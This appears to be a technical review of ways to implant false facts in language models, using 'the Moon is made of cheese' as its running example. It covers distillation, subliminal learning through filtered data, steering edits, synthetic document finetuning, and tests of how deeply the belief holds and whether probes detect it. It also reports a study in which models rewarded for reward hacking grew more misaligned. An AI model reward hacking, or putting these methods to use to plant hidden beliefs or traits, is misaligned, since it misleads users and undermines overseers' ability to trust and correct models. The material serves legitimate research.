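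The student may still learn to rely on the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues found this when they trained a student to perform tasks identified only by index number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. In one version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student then scored 68 per cent with the right number and 61 per cent with a wrong one, so it was mostly recognising the task from the input and ignoring the number. When every number appeared with inputs from all the tasks, the scores were 70 and 16 per cent, so the student was using the number.

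A Moon edit could go wrong in the same way. If all the out-of-scope prompts are about cookery and football, the student can reduce the loss to zero by saying that everything in the sky is made of cheese. Including prompts about Mars and Mercury would rule that out, and prompts about the Moon's orbit would rule out a student that says "cheese" whenever the word "Moon" appears. The edit can also be too narrow. A student that memorises the exact training questions can satisfy both terms of the loss and still answer "rock" when someone rewords them.

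### Early tests with false facts

Snell and colleagues tried distilling false facts into TK-Instruct, a version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 model that they had trained to follow instructions. They used one fact for each of the 34 relations in CounterFact. The teacher's prompt stated the new fact, told the model not to change unrelated ones, and gave worked examples with explanations. The scores below are the percentage of test prompts on which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one. Neighbouring facts are about other subjects with the same original answer. For example, Mars and the Moon share the answer "rock".

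| Model | Rewordings of the new fact | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 34 | 80 |
| Teacher | 73 | 58 |
| Student after distillation | 79 | 48 |
| GPT-3 with the same kind of prompt | 65 | 75 |

The student learned the new facts at least as well as the teacher knew them, but it lost 32 points on neighbouring facts. The teacher had already lost 22 of those points, so most of the damage came from copying a teacher that applied the edit too widely. GPT-3 did much better on neighbouring facts, so Snell and colleagues expected more capable models to largely solve the problem, but they could not distill GPT-3 to check. Their fact-editing experiment also lacked a separate term to keep the student close to the original model, which is the obvious remedy for mistakes copied from the teacher.

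They did use something similar when they taught the same model to add long numbers. They mixed 10,000 distillation examples with 65,536 ordinary ones so that the model wouldn't forget how to follow instructions. Its score on ordinary tasks was 57 before training and 58 afterwards.

In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) wanted to teach models about things that had appeared since their training, such as ChatGPT, well enough to draw inferences about them. A language model writes five continuations of a one-sentence definition. The teacher reads the definition followed by a continuation, while the student reads only the continuation. The loss compares their predictions at each token after the name of the thing defined. Before the name appears, the student's input doesn't show what the text is about, so training on those earlier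 tokens could change its answers about anything.

This loss also has no out-of-scope term, but it partly limits changes outside the edit's scope. Where the definition does not affect the next-word prediction, the teacher and student agree at the start of training, so the KL divergence is zero. With the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, distillation raised accuracy on simple inferences from 34.1 to 65.9 per cent and lowered accuracy on questions about other entities by 1.6 points. Finetuning on the definition raised accuracy on the inferences to 57.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on the other questions by 15.9 points.

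False facts were much harder to write into the weights. Padmanabhan and colleagues made 150 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and used a modified test of neighbouring facts, so the last column cannot be compared with the locality scores given earlier for ROME.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 |
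| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.3 | 42.7 | 40.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 |
| Distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that blatantly false statements may do more damage than true statements about new entities. One possible reason, seen in the worked example, is that the Moon and Mars already share a great deal inside the model, so a student has a hard time changing one without changing the other. A new name such as "ChatGPT" is a cleaner cue, because the model has few existing associations with it and the name rarely occurs in other questions.

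Both studies are mainly of historical interest because their models are old, but one of Padmanabhan and colleagues' control experiments has become more interesting with time. They gave the teacher the correct definition but replaced the continuations with text about other entities, adding only the right name at the front. On sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-Neo's perplexity still fell by 4.3, compared with 5.7 when the continuations were about the right entity. It fell by 2.1 when they left out the name. Most of what the student learned must therefore have come from the teacher's probabilities, since the text contained little or nothing about the new entity.

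### Training on the student's own answers

These early methods train the student on text that another model, or the student's own unedited version, wrote with the new fact in its context. In use, the student has to continue its own text. If it begins "The Moon is made of rock", that opening may never have come up in training, and the student could easily go on describing rock.

On-policy distillation avoids this gap. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position in that answer. Recent versions use one model in both roles. *CUSE* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models that handle images as well as text, gives the loss for this self-distillation, which in simpler notation is

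L(θ) = Σₜ KL(p(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎))

where x is the question, y₍<t₎ is what the student has written so far, and c is extra information that only the teacher sees. For a Moon edit, c would be the statement that the Moon is made of cheese.

*Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) applies the idea to facts contained in a passage of text. It argues that ordinary finetuning trains a model to reproduce the facts only after the passage's opening words, so the model can't combine them with other knowledge in its own answers. Self-distillation should help, because the teacher corrects the student's answers as it writes them. But the unedited student hasn't learned the new fact, so its answers may stray from the subject. Asked what a lunar mine would sell, it might write three paragraphs about titanium, which leaves the teacher few places to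 mention cheese, and the student learns little from the comparison.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that students learn a teacher's new skills but not its new facts. The experiments use an artificial task that requires a chain of steps drawing on learned facts. One teacher has learned extra facts, another has an extra skill, a third has both, and a control teacher has neither. All the students start from the same model and write their own answers.

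The direction of the KL divergence may be part of the explanation. That paper uses the reverse form, KL(p_θ ‖ p_T), which weights each word by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "cheese" a probability of 0.90 and the student gives it 0.01, and treat all other answers as a single alternative. The initial push on the student's score for "cheese", measured by the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that score, is 0.89 under the usual form of KL and about 0.07 under the reverse form. If the student's probability starts at one in a million, the push is still 0.90 under the usual form but only about 0.00002 under the reverse form. Either form therefore provides a usable signal for a skill the student already shows occasionally, but the reverse form provides almost none for a fact to which the student assigns a tiny probability.

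If the student can't separate the two sets of prompts, the reverse form also makes it average log-odds instead of probabilities. The probability of "cheese" then ends up at 0.23 when β = 1 and 0.02 when β = 9, compared with 0.455 and 0.099 under the usual form. Someone implanting a fact would therefore probably do better with the usual form, and could start with answers written by the teacher before moving to the student's own.

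The choice of c also matters. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) criticises earlier methods for inserting an isolated fact that conflicts with related facts. Its method, CODE, gives the teacher an explanation of what caused the change and trains the student to match the teacher's answers without seeing that explanation. In the Moon example, c could explain how the cheese got there and what happened to the tides, much like the "universe context" that Slocum and colleagues write before they train on synthetic documents. The student would then have a coherent set of answers to copy, but the editor would still have to invent the explanation.

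### Learning a vector from unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a steered teacher can pass its vector to a student through text unrelated to the trait the vector induces. In the standard experiment, a teacher prompted with "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because the instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and training on the teacher's output installs a similar vector in the student. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. They trained each student on 10,000 examples using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Another model had filtered out sequences containing anything that might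 suggest cats, such as the number 9 (cats are said to have nine lives).

They then measured two vectors:

v_teacher = mean[h₀(trait instruction, x) − h₀(neutral instruction, x)]

v_student = mean[h_student(neutral instruction, x) − h₀(neutral instruction, x)]

where h₀ is the original model's activation and x is a prompt from the training data. The first vector is the average shift that the instruction causes, and the second is the average shift that training causes. Their cosine similarity rose steadily during training. For a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, it stayed at about 0.1.

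Similarity alone doesn't establish that the vector causes the behaviour, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, students trained on its numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Students did acquire it from a teacher steered with v_teacher instead of instructed. In a finished student, resetting the component along v_student to its original value removed more than half of the trait. Adding v_student to the original model produced the trait without any training.

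The effect extends beyond a favourite animal to a persona. When asked to describe itself, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a pirate persona answered "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack". The same mechanism worked when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary instructions and answers.

Some traits didn't transfer. Across 16 animals, students learned a preference better when v_teacher was a stronger steering vector, with a correlation of 0.75 on Qwen. For four animals, including the giraffe and the frog, the vector had no effect when added to the original model, and the students didn't learn the preference. When teachers were steered with random vectors, the students' activations still moved in the same direction, although a random vector produced no recognisable trait.

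Numbers can carry such a vector because adding it to the activations has many small effects on the output besides making the teacher mention cats. Filtering removes every mention of cats but leaves slight changes in which numbers the teacher tends to produce. A student with the same original weights can reproduce those changes most easily by moving along the same direction, which also gives it the affection for cats. A different model represents the direction differently. In one comparison, vectors from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict instead of easier, which fits the finding that subliminal learning works poorly between models.

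This account has several limits. The student's vector did not reproduce the whole effect on Qwen, and Gemma learned much less than Qwen did. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, none of the three models they tried showed subliminal learning, although a weaker and less consistent copy of the vector sometimes appeared. Transfer also depended on the optimiser. Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately, gave reliable transfer, while plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without transfer. Other researchers report that plain gradient descent can work with careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not replicate that.

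Distillation is also limited by the amount of data it needs. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations of subliminal learning need tens of thousands of examples. It uses teachers steered with a known vector and treats the student's task as inferring that vector from noisy evidence. In such problems, errors too small to notice in any single update can dominate the final result. Correcting for how sensitive the model's output is to each direction brought the student's vector substantially closer to the teacher's. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) also tested steered teachers in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They found that a steered trait could reach students through benign data, to a degree that depended on the model.

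None of these experiments implanted a fact, but they suggest how an edit about the Moon could affect other subjects. A student that acquires a steering vector for "cheese" will lean towards cheese on those subjects too. An editor might have the steered teacher write ordinary text about history and arithmetic, delete every mention of the Moon and of cheese, and add the rest to the training data to keep the student otherwise normal. The student could still acquire the vector from that text. The original model, which already provides the target for the second term of the loss, is a safer source for the text used with that term.

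Training the student on answers about the Moon could also teach it to shift its activations on unrelated prompts, since shifting every activation along one direction may be easier to learn than shifting only those about the Moon. An editor could check by calculating v_student once on prompts about the Moon and once on unrelated prompts. If the two vectors have similar directions and lengths, the student has learned the general shift.

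A prompted teacher may be less prone to this problem. A single vector closely approximates the effect of the instructions that transferred in these experiments, such as an instruction to be fond of an animal. A statement about the Moon should change the teacher's activations strongly when the question concerns the Moon and only slightly when it doesn't, and no constant vector can reproduce that. This prediction would be easy to test with number sequences from a teacher prompted with the statement that the Moon is made of cheese.

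### Turning a vector into weights without training

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, skip the student altogether and calculate a weight change from the steering vector. Their method edits each attention head and each feed-forward neuron separately. If W is the matrix through which one of these components writes to the residual stream, the change is

ΔW = m v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is the steering vector for that part of the layer, scaled to length 1, k̂ is the direction of Wᵀv, also scaled to length 1, and m is the strength of the edit.

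On an input h, the change adds m(k̂ · h)v̂ to the component's output. Because k̂ points along Wᵀv, the factor k̂ · h is proportional to v · Wh, which is how much the component already writes along v. A positive m therefore amplifies the component's existing contribution along v, a small negative m reduces it, and neither changes the output on inputs where the component writes nothing along v.

To choose m, Sun and colleagues run the model on sample text and calculate g, the cosine between v and the component's output for an average input. Then

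m = sign(g) max(|g| − a, 0)/b

where a and b are positive settings. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 0.6, one with g = −0.5 gets −0.6, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit at all. This leaves most components alone when only a few have much to do with the behaviour.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on broad behaviours. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferred the true answer to a plausible false one on 53.1 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, up from 40.3, but its average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 65.8 to 62.7. Making Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse more harmful requests reduced average accuracy further, from 35.5 to 28.0. At matched accuracy, the method outperformed the best of three activation-steering methods by 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 17.2 per cent on safety.

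Steer2Edit also finetuned models on the examples of desired behaviour used to build its vectors. Finetuning all the weights tended to change the models' answers broadly, while rank-1 LoRA hardly changed them. This comparison doesn't settle whether Steer2Edit is better than distillation, because the finetuned models only imitated examples, without a teacher's probabilities to match or a second loss term to preserve their other answers.

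A more basic problem for implanting a fact is that Steer2Edit can only strengthen or weaken what a component already writes along v. If v points towards "cheese", the components that write most strongly along it are probably active on recipes and shopping lists, and amplifying them would do little to change the model's belief about the Moon. AlphaEdit, by contrast, was designed for single facts. When Sun and colleagues adapted it to truthfulness on the same Llama 3 model, the score was 39.9, no better than before the edit. Before trying Steer2Edit on the Moon, an editor could calculate v · Wh for every component on prompts about the Moon, Mars and cookery. If no component responds mainly to the Moon, training a student is the better choice, because Steer2Edit has nothing suitable to amplify.

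## Whether the model believes the new fact or only says it

A student model trained to match a teacher's answers about the Moon may learn only those answers. Slocum and colleagues designed tests to distinguish such a model from one that treats the new fact as knowledge. They divide belief depth into generality, robustness and internal representation.

### Three tests of belief depth

Generality is whether the model uses the new fact in tasks that depend on it but don't mention it. One false fact in the tests was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the edited model to write code for a smart oven and to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few assumptions. One was a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they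 run. A similar question about the Moon would be "Estimate how much food a base of a hundred people on the Moon would need to import each year." If the universe context makes the cheese edible, the estimate should be lower.

Robustness is whether the model keeps the new fact when it is challenged. In one test, the system prompt tells the model that it was just finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model is asked to find the errors in a passage that assumes the new fact. In the hardest test, a second model argues against the fact over four turns of conversation. If the new fact is that the Moon is made of cheese, a challenge could be "The Apollo astronauts brought back rock, so how can the Moon be made of cheese?"

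A test of internal representation measures whether the model's activations on the new fact resemble its activations on true statements. To do this, the experimenter would give the model the question "What is the Moon made of?", once with the answer "cheese" and once with the answer "rock", and read the activations instead of a reply.

For the first two properties, Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Excluding ambiguous answers makes the scores cleaner, but a model that gives many of them could still score well on the rest.

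### What a truth probe measures

A linear truth probe is a small classifier that takes an activation h and estimates the probability that the statement is true:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

Training adjusts the vector w and the constant c until the probe gives high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false multiple-choice items from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They used the final token's activation at layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B. After checking that the probe worked on other simple statements, they applied it to the implanted facts. An edit passed only if the probe classified the new fact as true and the original fact as false.

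The probe finds a direction that separates the statements in its training set, but that direction may represent something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a statement sounds, rather than truth itself. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the model uses the information when it answers. In models given only a false system prompt, the probe classified most of the false facts as true, even though the models often retracted them when challenged. The probe may therefore partly detect what is presented as true in the current conversation.

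A stricter test trains the probe on implanted facts as well. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They combined these with 20 facts they had not implanted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60, and tested it on the one left out. Including implanted true facts prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognising which facts came from synthetic text. When the facts were implanted with SDF, the probe detected none of the false events dated after the end of the model's training data and missed three of the five dated before it. It caught most of the less plausible facts.

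Even so, the model may believe an implanted fact that a probe can detect. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have been responding to that difference.

Probe results from Herasymenko's steered model would also be hard to interpret, because the map changes activations at most layers and the probe would be reading those altered activations. If a random map that moved activations equally far also made the probe classify "cheese" as true, the result would be weak evidence that the model believes the new fact.

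### Synthetic document finetuning

A model learns most of its facts from documents, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a new fact by training the model on more of them. Researchers set out the method in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues based their version on it. For the Moon it would go as follows:

1. The editor writes a universe context for a Moon made of cheese.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that would exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and then specific ideas for each kind, such as a news report about a lunar mining company.
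3. The language model writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
4. The editor puts the same short tag at the start of every document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. The target model trains on the mixture by predicting each next token, as in pretraining, except that the loss leaves out the tag.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues trained with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, and each set cost about $80 to generate. The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

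Distillation usually trains the student on the kind of answer the editor wants. SDF instead trains the model on articles that say the Moon is made of cheese, with no chats in which someone asks what the Moon is made of. If the model then answers "cheese" in a chat, the fact has already carried over from one kind of text to another.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on practical tasks, consequences and Fermi estimates. Direct questions therefore can't show whether a model has only memorised a description or has connected it with other knowledge. Documents worked better when they stated the fact clearly and agreed with the universe context. Realism mattered much less, and crediting the claims to well-known institutions made no difference.

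### Prompting, weight edits and SDF compared

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods on 24 false facts, implanting one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts fell into four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
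| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The prompting method used the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote to be as convincing as possible. The weight-editing method was AlphaEdit, with the universe context split into single-sentence claims and one edit made for each.

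Prompting and SDF both got the model to use the new facts in distant reasoning, although egregious facts often didn't carry over to practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest.

Prompted models often abandoned the new fact when challenged, while SDF models usually kept it, and many defended it with details from the universe context. For six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on belief. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but its answer was still 450°F.

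Events after the model's training cutoff provide the weakest evidence for SDF. Real events in that group, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were surprising, so the unedited model already found many of the false versions plausible.

AlphaEdit may have failed because of the form of its edits. Each edit links the activation at the end of a subject to a new answer, which suits "The capital of France is Rome" much better than "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", because the second sentence doesn't identify the amendment. Adding that information makes the subject longer and mixes the extra words into the activation that AlphaEdit edits. Making more edits with different wordings didn't reliably help.

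AlphaEdit changes feed-forward weights, whereas the cheese-Moon experiment applied a ridge-fitted map to activations while the model ran. Slocum and colleagues did not test that map, so their result applies to the Moon experiment only by analogy. Each of Herasymenko's sentence pairs also covered only one or two associations, which might leave the same kind of gaps. But the map acts at many layers throughout the answer, so it could introduce "cheese" in contexts that a weight edit would miss.

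### Why egregious facts stay brittle

SDF was least reliable on facts that contradict basic world knowledge, and the claim that the Moon is made of cheese is of this kind. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The unedited model's probabilities predicted fairly well which facts would hold. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. For most of their measures, this probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in SDF's success. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

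A likely reason is that many other facts support a basic fact. A few tens of thousands of documents can say that the Moon is made of cheese, but the model has also read about lunar craters, moonquakes and Apollo samples, and a question about any of these can lead it to conclude that the Moon is rock. If so, more varied documents should help, because they cover more of these related topics. There is some evidence for this. Most new facts needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious ones kept increasing beyond that. For one egregious fact, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the same amount of training used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000.

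Repeating an implanted fact in the prompt can weaken a model's belief in it. When Slocum and colleagues gave models trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) a system prompt that also asserted the implanted fact, belief in egregiously false facts fell significantly. The prompt may have drawn the model's attention to the conflict between the fact and its other knowledge.

### One model for any fact in the prompt

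SDF needs a new training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its system prompt. Each training example has a fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumes the fact is true, and the loss is computed only on the document. Across thousands of facts, the model can predict the documents better if it treats the contents of the tag as true. Some examples use true facts, so that the model doesn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. Others are ordinary chats with an empty tag, an irrelevant fact or no tag, which teach the model to behave normally when the tag isn't relevant to the question.

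An answer counts as belief only if it uses the fact without citing the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. "According to the provided facts, the Moon is made of cheese" would not count. On simple questions about facts that Qwen3-8B had not seen in training, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The same generator wrote the training and test facts, which probably raised the trained models' scores. The rate started lower on false claims from two public datasets, but it also rose with more training facts.

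The result was less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training, it acted on the tagged fact about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

When challenged, the trained Qwen3-8B also kept false facts less often than models trained on a single fact with ordinary SDF. After the model endorsed a fact, the user asked whether it was sure and then claimed that authoritative references contradicted the fact. The trained model kept the false fact through both objections in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model.

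Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag. This raised the survival rate against both objections to 55 per cent and brought the model level with ordinary SDF on some other tests. But they warn that training on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust, since the model could learn to hide where the fact came from without believing it more strongly. An early run at a higher learning rate illustrates the problem, because the model's belief rate reached 1.0 while its reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

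Another experiment used teacher–student distillation. Each teacher was a model trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to believe one fact, and a single student learned from the teachers' reasoning and answers. The student came close to the individual SDF models, but building a consistent teacher for every fact was impractical at scale.

### Looking for signs of disbelief

Because a trained model might have learned to hide its doubts, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens. Applying the unembedding matrix U partway through a model gives a rough reading, because middle layers don't represent words in quite the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation hₗ by a matrix Jₗ, which approximates the effect of a small change at layer l on the final activation:

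scores = U · LN(Jₗhₗ)

They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", including Chinese equivalents. These are the average counts just after the model has read a fact in the tag:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
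| SDF on one fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

By this measure, the model trained on the tag no longer registers a false fact as false. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so a mismatch between the old lens and the trained model is probably not the cause. But training also reduced the count for false statements placed in the system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to roughly 0.3. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because training made the model less likely to register anything in the prompt as false.

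Before reinforcement learning, the lens also failed to predict which facts the model would keep in an argument. The correlation between the falsity count and how often the model kept a fact was 0.03. The count was close to zero for nearly every fact, yet the model did not keep the false fact in more than half of the conversations. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the count had some predictive value.

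### When the tests themselves mislead

A model can pass a belief test without holding the belief. One experimenter tested for this by instructing Llama 3.3 70B, in the system prompt, only to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. The model scored 100 per cent on all four main belief measures from the April 2025 work, and almost as high when the prompt also pressed it to doubt the claim.

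Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction and got a different result. When told to pretend, the model scored well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Their harder test therefore detects some role-play, but how much seems to depend on how the challenge is worded.

The honey experimenter then tried a false claim that a role-playing model should refuse to go along with if it had been trained to avoid harm. The claim was that bleach makes a good sports drink, and the questions came from users who were about to drink it undiluted. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 later gave harmful answers in a scenario that its reasoning described as fictional, so harmful answers don't rule out role-play either.

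Another way to test a belief is to see how it affects later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as making a program exit before its tests run. Their roughly 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find such flaws. The trained model expressed this view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it when challenged.

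The researchers then rewarded the model for reward hacking on coding problems. This is known to make models misbehave in other ways, such as framing a colleague, but telling the model during training that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior. If SDF had implanted that idea deeply, it should have had the same protective effect. Instead, the SDF models became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36.

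Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add an association but does not easily override an existing one. When their documents linked reward hacking with ethical views that the model had not previously connected with it, later training did bring out those views. Approval of reward hacking is a value judgement, so the result may not apply to facts about the Moon. They also used only behavioural tests, not truth probes. Still, teaching a model that the Moon is made of cheese requires overriding an existing belief, and passing behavioural tests would not show how the model learns from later training.

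A safety researcher has proposed a tougher standard, in which an experimenter implants a hundred false facts, trains the model to tell true from false on fifty of them, and tests it on the other fifty. If the model succeeds, it must have kept some usable distinction between implanted and genuine knowledge. The stricter truth probe works similarly but can find only distinctions that lie along a single direction at one layer.

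### Whether a model can notice that it is being steered

A model might also give the new answer while detecting that its activations have been altered. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added a vector for a concept such as "London" about two-thirds of the way through a model's layers and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters reported the vector in at most 8.1 per cent of trials. A steered model's failure to mention steering is therefore not evidence that it believes what it says.

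The models could learn to notice steering. After LoRA training on 500 concepts, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for new concepts and named the right concept 71.2 per cent of the time, with no false alarms when there was no vector. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3 per cent. On Gemma 2 9B, detection worked for vectors that pointed in much the same direction as those from the training method, but almost never for others. The cheese-Moon map moves activations by different amounts at many layers, so models trained this way might well miss it.

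A model can learn to report steering and still assert the false fact, so its report and its answer need separate tests. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards specific wrong answers to 150 factual questions. Each gave the wrong answer more often after it was trained to report steering, with the rate for Gemma 2 9B rising from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

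When Slocum and colleagues told SDF models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was, some named the implanted fact. But the models named it about as often when told that the information was true, so their answers gave no sign that they represented the fact as false. When the training data included the tag and the added web pages, the models could hardly identify the fact.

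### What a fluent justification shows

A model can produce fluent justifications for a claim whether or not it holds the belief deeply. In one test, Sutradhar and Roger gave OLMo-2-7B a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the user objected that Apple's own history page gives Cupertino and 1976, the model replied that a rebranding in 2006 had caused the confusion, and supplied a street address for the original office. This is a better defence than the steered Gemma's account of a cheese Moon because it at least answers the objection, but it may depend entirely on one sentence in the prompt. Without the tag, Qwen3-8B, trained by the same method, asserted such facts no more often than the original model.

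A justification shows that the edited model can still write coherent text and that the new fact can affect more than a single word. It is stronger evidence of belief if the model works out a consequence that the editor specified in the universe context but left out of the training data and the prompt. Invented history is weaker evidence, because a model can produce it for almost any claim it has already made.

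The length of an answer adds less evidence of belief than it seems to. Slocum and colleagues found that once a model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely reversed it, whether the answer was true or false. Most of a long defence may therefore follow from its opening sentence, and a steering map applies the same push throughout the response. Twenty short answers from separate conversations, some of them to indirect questions like the one about imported food, would be better evidence of belief than one long explanation of why the Moon is cheese.

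## How to test whether an edit has spread

The belief tests cover only the new fact, so a separate test is needed to check whether the edit also changed the model's answers about Mars, cheddar or the capital of Peru. A reader of the cheese-Moon post proposed one in the comments. It would ask the steered model whether the inner planets are made of rock, what Jupiter's moons are like, and whether there are cows on the Moon. It would also check whether the model can discuss cheeses with a chalky texture or the caves where people make cheese, and how it scores on basic functional tests.

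The experiment's author predicted that the edit would probably not change answers about the inner planets or Jupiter's moons unless the prompt led back to the Moon. A question about mining on the Moon might get an answer about cheese mining, but a question about cows would get the usual answer, that there are none in space. People who replied said the edit was more precise than expected, but they gave no scores or sample answers about chalky cheeses.

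The prediction about the planets is the most doubtful, because nothing in the fitted map checks whether a prompt concerns the Moon.

### Eight groups of questions

The editor first writes the universe context, which determines the answers that should change, and then sorts the questions by how closely they relate to the edited fact.

| Group | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | If you dug a hole on the Moon, what would you dig through? | Yes |
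| Implied facts | What would a lunar mine produce? | Yes, as the universe context specifies |
| Other facts about the Moon | How long does the Moon take to orbit the Earth? | No, unless the universe context changes it |
| Similar objects | What is Jupiter's moon Io made of? | No |
| Other uses of "cheese" | Which cheeses have a chalky texture? | No |
| Unrelated facts | What is the capital of Peru? | No |
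| General abilities | Arithmetic, or a multiple-choice exam | No |
| Other languages | Woraus besteht der Mond? | The same as in English |

Some questions are hard to categorize, such as the reader's question about cows. It seems to belong with the questions on other Moon facts, but ordinary cheese is made from milk, so a Moon made of it would have needed a source of milk. The universe context has to include an explanation of where the cheese came from before anyone can grade the answer.

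*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) sorts facts in a similar way for more realistic edits. If the edit changes the US president from Biden to Trump, the first lady must change too, while the country's capital, currency, language and continent stay the same. Logical rules generate the facts that should change. No such rules exist for the belief that the Moon is made of cheese, so two people could sort the questions independently and drop any they disagree on.

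A language model can write many of the test questions whose answers an edit should not change. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses a prompt to generate three per edit, about facts that the unedited model probably knows, and excludes topics that other edits in the batch might change. For the Moon edit, the prompt should exclude density, tides and anything else that the universe context leaves open.

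### From random facts to neighbouring ones

Early tests for collateral change asked about random facts, which rarely detects it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 per cent of unrelated questions correctly before editing, and between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent after editing with each of seven methods.

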